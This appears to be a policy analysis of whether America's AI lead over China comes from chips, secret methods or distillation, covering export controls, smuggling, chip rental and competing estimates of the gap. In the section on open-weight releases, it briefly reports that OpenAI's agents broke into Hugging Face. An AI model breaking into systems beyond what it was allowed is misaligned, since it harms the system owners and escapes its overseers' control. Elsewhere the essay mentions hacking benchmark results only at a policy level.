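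MIRI and Aschenbrenner therefore agree that methods are powerful, but he wants American laboratories to keep improving theirs in secret, while MIRI wants everyone to stop the research. A ban on this research is also much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. An inspector can count machines, but this research takes only a few people and a small cluster, so verifying a ban would mean watching researchers in every participating country. The failed American attempt to restrict RSA encryption concerned a single algorithm, whereas this ban would cover a whole field.

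### Chips are still needed to use a secret

The most serious objection to the secrets case is that a stolen method is of little use without the chips to apply it. Large-scale reinforcement learning and the research behind it both take enormous amounts of compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, by Tom's Hardware (2026), estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI also expected the GPT-5 exception to end soon, with GPT-6 using more training compute than GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training added little to total compute while it was a hundredth the size of pre-training, but one estimate has it growing 10-fold every four months, and at that rate it would catch up in eight months.

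Those who think leads rest on secrets reply that most of this compute goes into finding out what works, so a rival who learns the answer can skip much of the search. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A thief who knew which run to make could in principle get the same model with a tenth of the compute, which matches the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the thief would still need its own tests and some of OpenAI's experiments were for later models. For MiniMax, a Chinese developer, Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12% of research and development compute, excluding the company's main video model, so this follower doesn't seem to have skipped many experiments.

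Many AI chips are also outside the leading laboratories. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. A company that learned the leaders' methods might rent enough chips to apply them, though much of that outside supply is already in use for other work.

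The strength of the reply depends on how many chips the rival has. Under the assumptions of the first section's example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and all of its methods would still be about 10 months behind. If two companies have about the same number of chips, methods and data account for nearly all of the gap between them. The evidence for secrets is strongest in comparisons among American companies, which can all buy the best chips. We can learn much less from it about what a Chinese laboratory with far fewer chips would gain from a leak.

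## The case that no lead lasts

Supporters of chip controls and of tighter lab security both believe a government can make a lead last by guarding the right thing. Skeptics expect followers to reproduce whatever the leader has shown to be possible, often within months, and want governments to prepare for that. Few of them would scrap controls altogether, but they think controls can only buy time.

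### Why controls leak

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank, assumes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Smugglers reportedly move chips to China through third countries, and developers who are short of chips find more efficient methods. Its main example of such a developer is DeepSeek, which is weak evidence if the company had as many chips as Amodei thinks. Chatham House would keep export controls and add compute thresholds, limits on who can use a model and how heavily, and identity checks on cloud customers, because evading all of these is much harder than evading one.

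*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in *The Cairo Review*, rejects the goal of chip controls as well as the method. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over its rivals. The author considers this speculative. He thought China already had enough compute for at least two more generations of models, and he expected the pressure from the controls to ease as China's own chip industry grew. In his view, the controls had also cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and blocked an international agreement on AI safety.

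*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, though it doesn't claim that compute is irrelevant. Ukraine's army uses models with millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train models to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. A lead in large general-purpose models gives no monopoly on weapons like these. But both examples concern target recognition, so they are poor evidence on whether hacking or designing a pathogen requires a large model.

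### How one efficiency gain helps leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread while the leader stays ahead. Chips get cheaper for the same performance and methods improve, so a dollar spent on training buys a more capable model each year. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability as it gets cheaper. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same budget.

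Training costs can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Suppose costs keep falling tenfold every two years, and three developers with fixed budgets share every improvement. Suppose also, as in Amodei's illustration, that a $1 million model at first solves 20% of a set of coding tasks and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points.

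| Year | Cost of a model that solves 60% | $100 million developer | $10 million developer | $1 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | $10 million | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | $1 million | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | $100,000 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | $10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The falling cost in the second column is the access effect, and the rising scores in the other columns are the performance effect. The middle developer can first solve 60% of the tasks in year 2, and the smallest can in year 4. But until year 4, the richest developer stays 20 points and two years ahead of the middle one. Under this mechanism, the leader can stay ahead of the others even though no lead in a particular capability lasts.

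After year 4 the leader has solved every task and the others catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give the example of handwritten digit recognition, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expect something similar more widely. They argue that each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement, so models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones.

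Diminishing returns on each dollar aren't enough to close the gap, though. In the table, every 20 points cost ten times as much as the last 20, yet the gap stays open until the leader reaches the ceiling. It closes only if each tenfold increase in spending adds less than the one before. For many office tasks the ceiling may be close, and one executive quoted in The Week's *AI* said his business just needed "something good enough". In war or scientific research, where a better model keeps being useful, the ceiling may be very far away.

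Real leaders also raise their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, roughly 20 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. If the richest developer in the table tripled its spending every year while the others' budgets stayed the same, by year 2 it would be almost four years ahead of the middle developer instead of two. The middle developer would still reach 60% in year 2. Unlike higher spending, secrecy slows the followers as well as lengthening the leader's lead, because the access effect depends on followers getting the better methods.

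The table also casts doubt on the claim that followers catch up within months, since the followers in it take two to four years. A follower catches up in months if its budget is growing too. At the growth rates in the first section, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about 10 months behind. Only a few rich companies are in that position. Everyone else would wait years, unless somebody gave them a finished model.

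### What an open-weight release changes

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its most capable model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and describes it as the first open model of that size. The company admits that K3 trails the best American models. In a British and American government test, K3 got through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

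Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so a copy fits on a two-terabyte drive. Once thousands of people can download the weights, nobody can recall them. Lab security can no longer protect them, and limits on training compute don't affect people who can use the model without training it.

K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts (blocks of weights) for each token, but all of them have to stay loaded, so running it still takes many chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, which means chip controls can still limit how many copies a rival runs. A large company or a government can manage 64 chips, but most individuals can't. They can rent access instead, and seven providers offered K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. The licence requires big companies that sell access to models to reach an agreement with Moonshot first, but a spy agency can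 ignore it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded by saying that sanctions were "on the table" (Thorbecke, *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*), and reports followed that the White House might ban Chinese models. A coalition of about 200 small technology companies replied that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models' spread. These companies want cheap models, just as OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from losing a cheap competitor. But the coalition is right that a ban wouldn't stop the spread, because copies held abroad would remain. A ban could also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Hugging Face's staff used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in their response (ChinaTechNews, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, 2026).

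K3 is weaker evidence that followers can catch up unaided. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official claims Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagrees. If the official is right, stricter enforcement might have delayed K3, although it couldn't undo the release. Fast spread also depends on a few companies choosing to publish their models. If Moonshot and its Chinese competitors kept their next models private, small groups would have to wait for training costs to fall.

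### Using the time before a capability spreads

If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, governments need to make good use of the time between its discovery and its spread to hostile actors. Pilz and colleagues expect the richest developers to discover most of these capabilities first, so they want these companies to test their models thoroughly and share the results with governments. The leader can then use its better model for defence, for example by finding software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them.

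Organisations have to fix software flaws as well as find them. Anthropic says an early version of its strongest model discovered serious flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, warn that AI models may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also point out that AI-run attacks so far have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Fixing these weaknesses protects an organisation whichever country built the attacker's model and however long the American lead lasts.

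Defenders can also restrict the other things an attacker needs. The shorter conference version of Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, so that a person who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still can't make it.

Rules on access to the newest models can prolong a lead, but crude rules do harm. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a reserve.

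Governments also need to know how much time is left. Gupta and Reddie propose continuous tests of what people can do with particular combinations of data, methods and chips. If a team automated the discovery of software flaws using mid-range chips, for example, officials would know the capability had spread and would update their export rules.

The Cairo Review essay proposes using the time to negotiate, through regular US-China talks on AGI and a revival of the international safety process that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. It suggests looser controls on chips for running models as a possible confidence-building measure. It also calls for the whole industry to publish its weights, so that governments can see how close each side is. Pilz and colleagues would give weights only to responsible researchers, because publication ends the interval at once. Their position fits the case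 for adaptation better, since defenders need that interval to prepare.

Adaptation will not work everywhere. Pilz and colleagues think biology may favour attackers, since even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model. Some biological tools also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousand times less than GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to prevent the development of capabilities that defenders can't counter and models that nobody can control, even by suspending some kinds of research.

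### When months are decisive

Critics reply that a lead of a few months could decide the contest. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader eight months ahead has models that handle tasks four times as long. If the trend continued for two or three more years, models would do work that takes people months or years. In a war, the side with more and better chips could also run more copies of its models. Even a small advantage can be worth a lot in direct competition, as in financial trading, where the slightly faster firm takes the profit.

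Supporters of adaptation can answer that a lead is decisive only if its holder can use it in time. Nobody will know exactly when a model crosses the line. The Cairo Review essay warns that a government that thinks its rival is about to win might attack data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. This is a good reason not to seek a decisive lead, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

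Supporters of adaptation must also accept that months matter, because their plan relies on them. A leader that is six months ahead has six months to fix the flaws its model finds. The supporters disagree with the critics mainly about whether to use that time for defence or for winning.

Adaptation would help least if AI models began to speed up AI research substantially. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the leader could then use its models as automated researchers and pull further ahead. Old capabilities would keep spreading, and patched software and DNA screening would still protect people against criminals and small groups. But these defenses would be much less useful against a state whose models were improving faster than everyone else's.

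## How far China trails the United States, and what the gap reveals

Some estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models two to nine months behind American ones, while others give the gap as a percentage that cannot be converted into months. Some of the spread reflects real change during the year, but much of it depends on which tests the evaluators chose and how they combined the results into one number.

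### Gaps in months

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap, from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score on its Capabilities Index and counts how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it.

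A gap measured in months can grow by at most one month each month. If an American company releases a far better model tomorrow, the best Chinese model still matches the same older American model, so the lag in months doesn't change, but the lag in points grows at once. Epoch AI (2026) later found that the best open-weight models, led by Chinese ones, trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points from January 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, yet OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The best American score barely moved between August and mid-November 2025, then rose 8 or 9 points in five months.

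The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a larger figure. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Its method comes from the marking of exams and treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

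p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates these numbers from which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

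CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. Its chart shows the gap widening, while The Decoder notes that an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows the gap holding fairly steady.

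In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap was narrowing, at least for hacking. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

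### Gaps in percentages

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

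Dividing the gap between two ratings by a rating gives a meaningless percentage, because only differences between ratings matter and the scale's zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's rating would leave every prediction the same, but the American lead would become 39 / 464, or 8.4%. Adding 1,000 would make it 1.6%. CAISI's scale also has an arbitrary zero, and the same calculation there would give GPT-5.5 a 58% lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

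The 39 points do have a meaning as a rate of wins:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56%

Voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, up from just under 51% in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed the leading American model by 5 points. The American lead on Arena therefore grew during a year in which Stanford HAI describes the gap as closed. The lead is still small, but Arena is poorly suited to showing a large one, because voters choose on style when both models answer an ordinary question well. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

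Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October 2026, according to Mint. The earlier readings in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) were 6% in June, 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. The October figure compares scores on LiveBench, a public set of tests, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Percentage gaps at least make sense on LiveBench, where zero means a model got everything wrong. But near the top of the scale, a small percentage difference in scores can mean a much larger one in errors. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more.

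Weeks later, in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The same calculation gives a gap of 28%. Chinese models can't have fallen that far behind in a few weeks, so most of the jump from 3% to 28% must come from the change of test.

Estimates of the gap vary with the measure used, even within a single study. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, applied three measures to its data in March 2026 and found gaps of 1.4% to 6.8%.

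### Why the measures disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the problem best because several groups have measured it. CAISI notes that, according to DeepSeek's own results, the model is about as capable as American models released two months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb, finds almost the same lag using the Artificial Analysis index.

| Measured by | Tests | Months behind |
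|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | more than 7 |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | about 8 |

Developers choose tests on which their models do well and run them under favourable conditions. SPAR compared 194 scores that developers had reported with independent results for the same model and test. The developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average, which is larger than most of the percentage-point gaps between the two countries. The difference between Chinese and American developers in this respect was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Comparing a Chinese company's own figure with an independent figure for an American model will therefore understate the gap, and the reverse comparison will exaggerate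 it.

Old tests also have too few difficult questions to separate strong models. GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on four of CAISI's nine tests, so a model well behind it could still come within a few points. Long tasks can show larger differences because a model has to get many steps right in a row. That may be why AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind on the simulated network than on the short tasks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, though, because it has only a few such simulations.

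Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within hours the model took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, scaling01 counts 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and 12 on which it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5.

That same month the two government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code and measures how far it gets towards a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on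 average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the tests measured what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets. The institutes also call the results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Still, a 44-point gap on one test and first place on another can both be accurate, because a country's lag in "AI" is an average over skills and depends largely on which skills are included.

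### If the lead comes from compute

If the American lead over China rests on compute, the gap should follow the ratio between the two countries' stocks of chips. Those stocks change slowly, so the gap should too.

The gap has varied too much for chips alone to explain it. At the growth rates in the first section, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a 14-month lead corresponds to a 24-fold advantage and a 4-month lead to a 2.5-fold advantage. Chips alone would explain both leads only if the American advantage in chips had shrunk by a factor of almost ten. The 14-month gap dates from when Chinese developers had only recently entered the field, so it may reflect their late start more than their chips. But the smaller changes since then, such as the narrowing that AISI measured between 2025 and mid-2026, are also hard to attribute to chips, because the American chip advantage would have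 had to shrink while Washington was trying to enlarge it. Smuggling and rented chips might explain such a decline, though nobody has a good count of either.

Estimates of training compute for single models fit even less well. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Moonshot used 4.2×10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4, which came out four months earlier, used about 120 times as much compute and scored only 2 or 3 points higher on the index. By the formula for a lead, a 120-fold compute advantage should produce a 21-month lead if methods are equal.

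GPT-5 is a cleaner test. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, which Epoch labels speculative, is 6.6×10^25 FLOP, about 16 times the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking. At the usual rate of growth, a Chinese developer using the same methods would have needed 12 months from November 2025 to close that gap. Chinese models such as GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 on the index only five months later, in April 2026. Normal growth over five months gives roughly a 3-fold gain, so a factor of about 5 had to come from elsewhere, possibly a much larger training run, better methods or distillation.

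### If the lead comes from secrets

If leads rest on secrets, the leader should jump ahead when it finds a new method and lose that advantage when the method leaks or rivals copy or rediscover it. The gap should then look like a series of steps, each lasting about as long as a method stays secret.

The gap has moved in steps, but the steps vary in length. China took 14 months to pass GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came a little over four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model passed it until Kimi K2.5 did in January 2026, nine months later. GPT-5 kept its lead for about eight months.

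The shortest of these delays followed the model whose advantage came most clearly from a new method, while GPT-4 owed much of its advantage to the size of its training run. This suggests that followers copy methods faster than they build up scale. But this inference depends on one short delay, and a supporter of the secrets view can reasonably answer that some secrets are harder to work out than others. Unless somebody estimates in advance how long a particular secret will last, any series of delays is compatible with the secrets view.

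### If the gap is small because of distillation

Distillation could explain why the American lead is so short, though not why the United States leads. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, their models should be strongest in skills that any customer can draw out of an American model, and the gap should be smaller on public tests than on tests outsiders have never seen.

CAISI's scores seem to fit. Two of its nine tests were "held out", meaning developers could not have trained on the questions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

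| Test | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | yes | 78 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | yes | 79 | 46 | no score |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | no | 71 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | no | 81 | 74 | 73 |
| FrontierScience | no | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | no | 96 | 90 | 87 |
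| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | no | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | no | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | no | 99 | 96 | 92 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 and 34 points on the held-out tests, but by an average of only 4 points on the six public tests of coding, science and mathematics. The difference suggests that the model has learned publicly available answers without acquiring all of the ability needed to work them out.

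The last column weakens that reading considerably. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from the same company as GPT-5.5, has almost the same profile, 37 points behind on PortBench and an average of 7 behind on the six public tests. It may also be distilled, since companies often distil small models from their own large ones. But OpenAI didn't need false accounts to reach its own model, so the pattern alone can't show that a developer took outputs without permission. Differences in test difficulty explain it at least as well. DeepSeek's largest deficit, 39 points, is on the hacking test, which CAISI assembled from challenges on a public platform. CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks, but it still suggests that weaker models fall behind on hard tests, not only on unseen ones.

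The Decoder argues that because Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, answers collected from its models would contain few examples of it. A developer that trained on those answers would get a model that is good at coding but poor at hacking, as Kimi K3 is. The argument is relevant to a White House official's accusation that Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, distilled Claude Fable.

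AISI's results are evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that blocked access held Chinese models back in hacking. If it had, they should trail further in hacking than in general ability, but GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short hacking tasks, the same as Epoch AI's average for open-weight models on all kinds of tests. Kimi K3 also faced a harder comparison because it arrived only three months after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. A follower could be as far behind as Kimi K3 was after such jumps, whether they came from chips, a secret method or outputs it couldn't copy.

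### A rough check with the formula

The formula for a lead can also turn the 7-month average into a ratio. At the same 15-fold yearly growth, a lead of 7 months means that the leader has

15^(7/12) = 4.9

times the follower's effective compute. The real ratio of chips is close to this. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites an analysis by the US Federal Reserve in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute in 2025 and China 14%. That is a 5.3-fold advantage, which the formula converts into 7.4 months. On its face, chips account for the whole gap and secrets for none of it.

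The match proves little, because other reasonable inputs would have matched almost as well or not at all. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, a 7-month lead requires a 10-fold advantage. At Patel and Han's 1.57-fold, it requires only a little over 3-fold. Estimates of the chip ratio also vary. CSIS's chip count gives a 3.1-fold ratio, which implies a 5-month lead, and the 11-fold advantage that Anthropic expects from tighter controls implies a lead of about 11 months. The check could hardly have failed, because all these leads fall inside Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months.

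It also relies on national totals, which CSIS warned against. The 16-fold difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking is three times the national ratio. The formula depends only on the product of compute and efficiency. If American companies had methods four times as efficient as Chinese ones, and distillation gave Chinese developers a 4-fold gain, the two would cancel and the lead would again be about 7 months, even though secrets and distillation had both affected it.

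### Why autumn 2026 doesn't settle it

A sudden change in one of the causes of the gap would be more informative than any average, and one seemed to occur in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that in September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. By late November, Tom's Hardware thought Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, but it named no source for the estimate. It also mentions an Epoch AI analysis that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which Fable 5.2 has since overtaken.

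In the same weeks, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation. Either change would have the same effect on a leaderboard, where Chinese scores would stop keeping up. DeepSeek was moving to Huawei's chips while reportedly struggling with the new barriers to distillation, so a weak DeepSeek model could be the result of either. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. This is the best evidence for the chip explanation, but a delay doesn't show that the models were weaker.

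American companies also released stronger models that autumn. If they had found new methods, the gap would have widened even without new restrictions. Artificial Analysis changed its index during those weeks too, adding tests such as one for how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Some of the 18-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore reflects the new scoring. Measuring how much would require comparing old and new models on the same version of the index.

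The new rules and defences may also have contributed less to the autumn gap than the coincidence in timing suggests. Developers spend months collecting data and training a model before releasing it, so much of the training for a model on the leaderboard in late November probably took place before these measures could affect it. If so, their full effect should appear only in the models of 2027.

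## Whether chip export controls hold Chinese developers back

The size of the gap can't show what causes it. Chip controls offer a more direct test, because Washington has changed China's supply of chips on known dates. The test is messy, though, because the rules had loopholes, smugglers evaded them and the government reversed itself several times.

### How the controls developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls and issues the licences. The rules apply to chips above a set performance level, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology.

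The first broad export controls, in October 2022, limited chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS switched to a limit on performance density (computing power per unit of chip area), which ended sales of the H800. The revision also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, and covered more chipmaking machines, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limit.

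In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It let a customer buy about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 chip in April, announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and dropped the H20 restriction in July, but Beijing then limited H20 imports.

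The most generous loosening of the controls since 2022 came in December 2025, when the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

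### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually buy servers through a company in a third country that poses as the real customer, and brokers then send them on to China. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips this way. The prosecutors trace only $510 million of those servers to China, all in April and May 2025, though they allege that most of the front company's orders ended up there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which collects such cases, also covers Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

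Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, each worth the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Public allegations of chip diversion add up to nearly 300,000 of these by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate combines two approaches. The first adjusts the public allegations for false claims and undetected schemes, and the second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their typical sales. The two gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Both rest on guesses, especially that the public learns of about a quarter of all diversion, a figure drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

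The median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of the AI computing power inside China. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The Supermicro chips were worth about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the chips in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate would be worth almost $12 billion. Either smugglers can hide more than he expected, at least over two years and many schemes, or the true number of chips is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, which would be worth about $5 billion.

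### Rented chips

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that the rules didn't apply to selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. The 2023 revision barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for" a Chinese company, but it left open whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

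Chips rented abroad make up about 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027, according to an Institute for Progress estimate that Garcia Herrero (2026) cites in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. She estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in the four countries has Chinese owners or tenants. There are no public data on who the tenants are, and that share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

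ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made or rented chips equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million). By Epoch AI's count, the leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China would have access to about 14%. Counting by location instead of access, Epoch AI finds that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

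### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close the rental gap. The rule took effect three days later, while the bureau was still collecting comments. Sending an advanced chip to a data centre outside the United States now requires a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres with shared computing or linked networks count as one.

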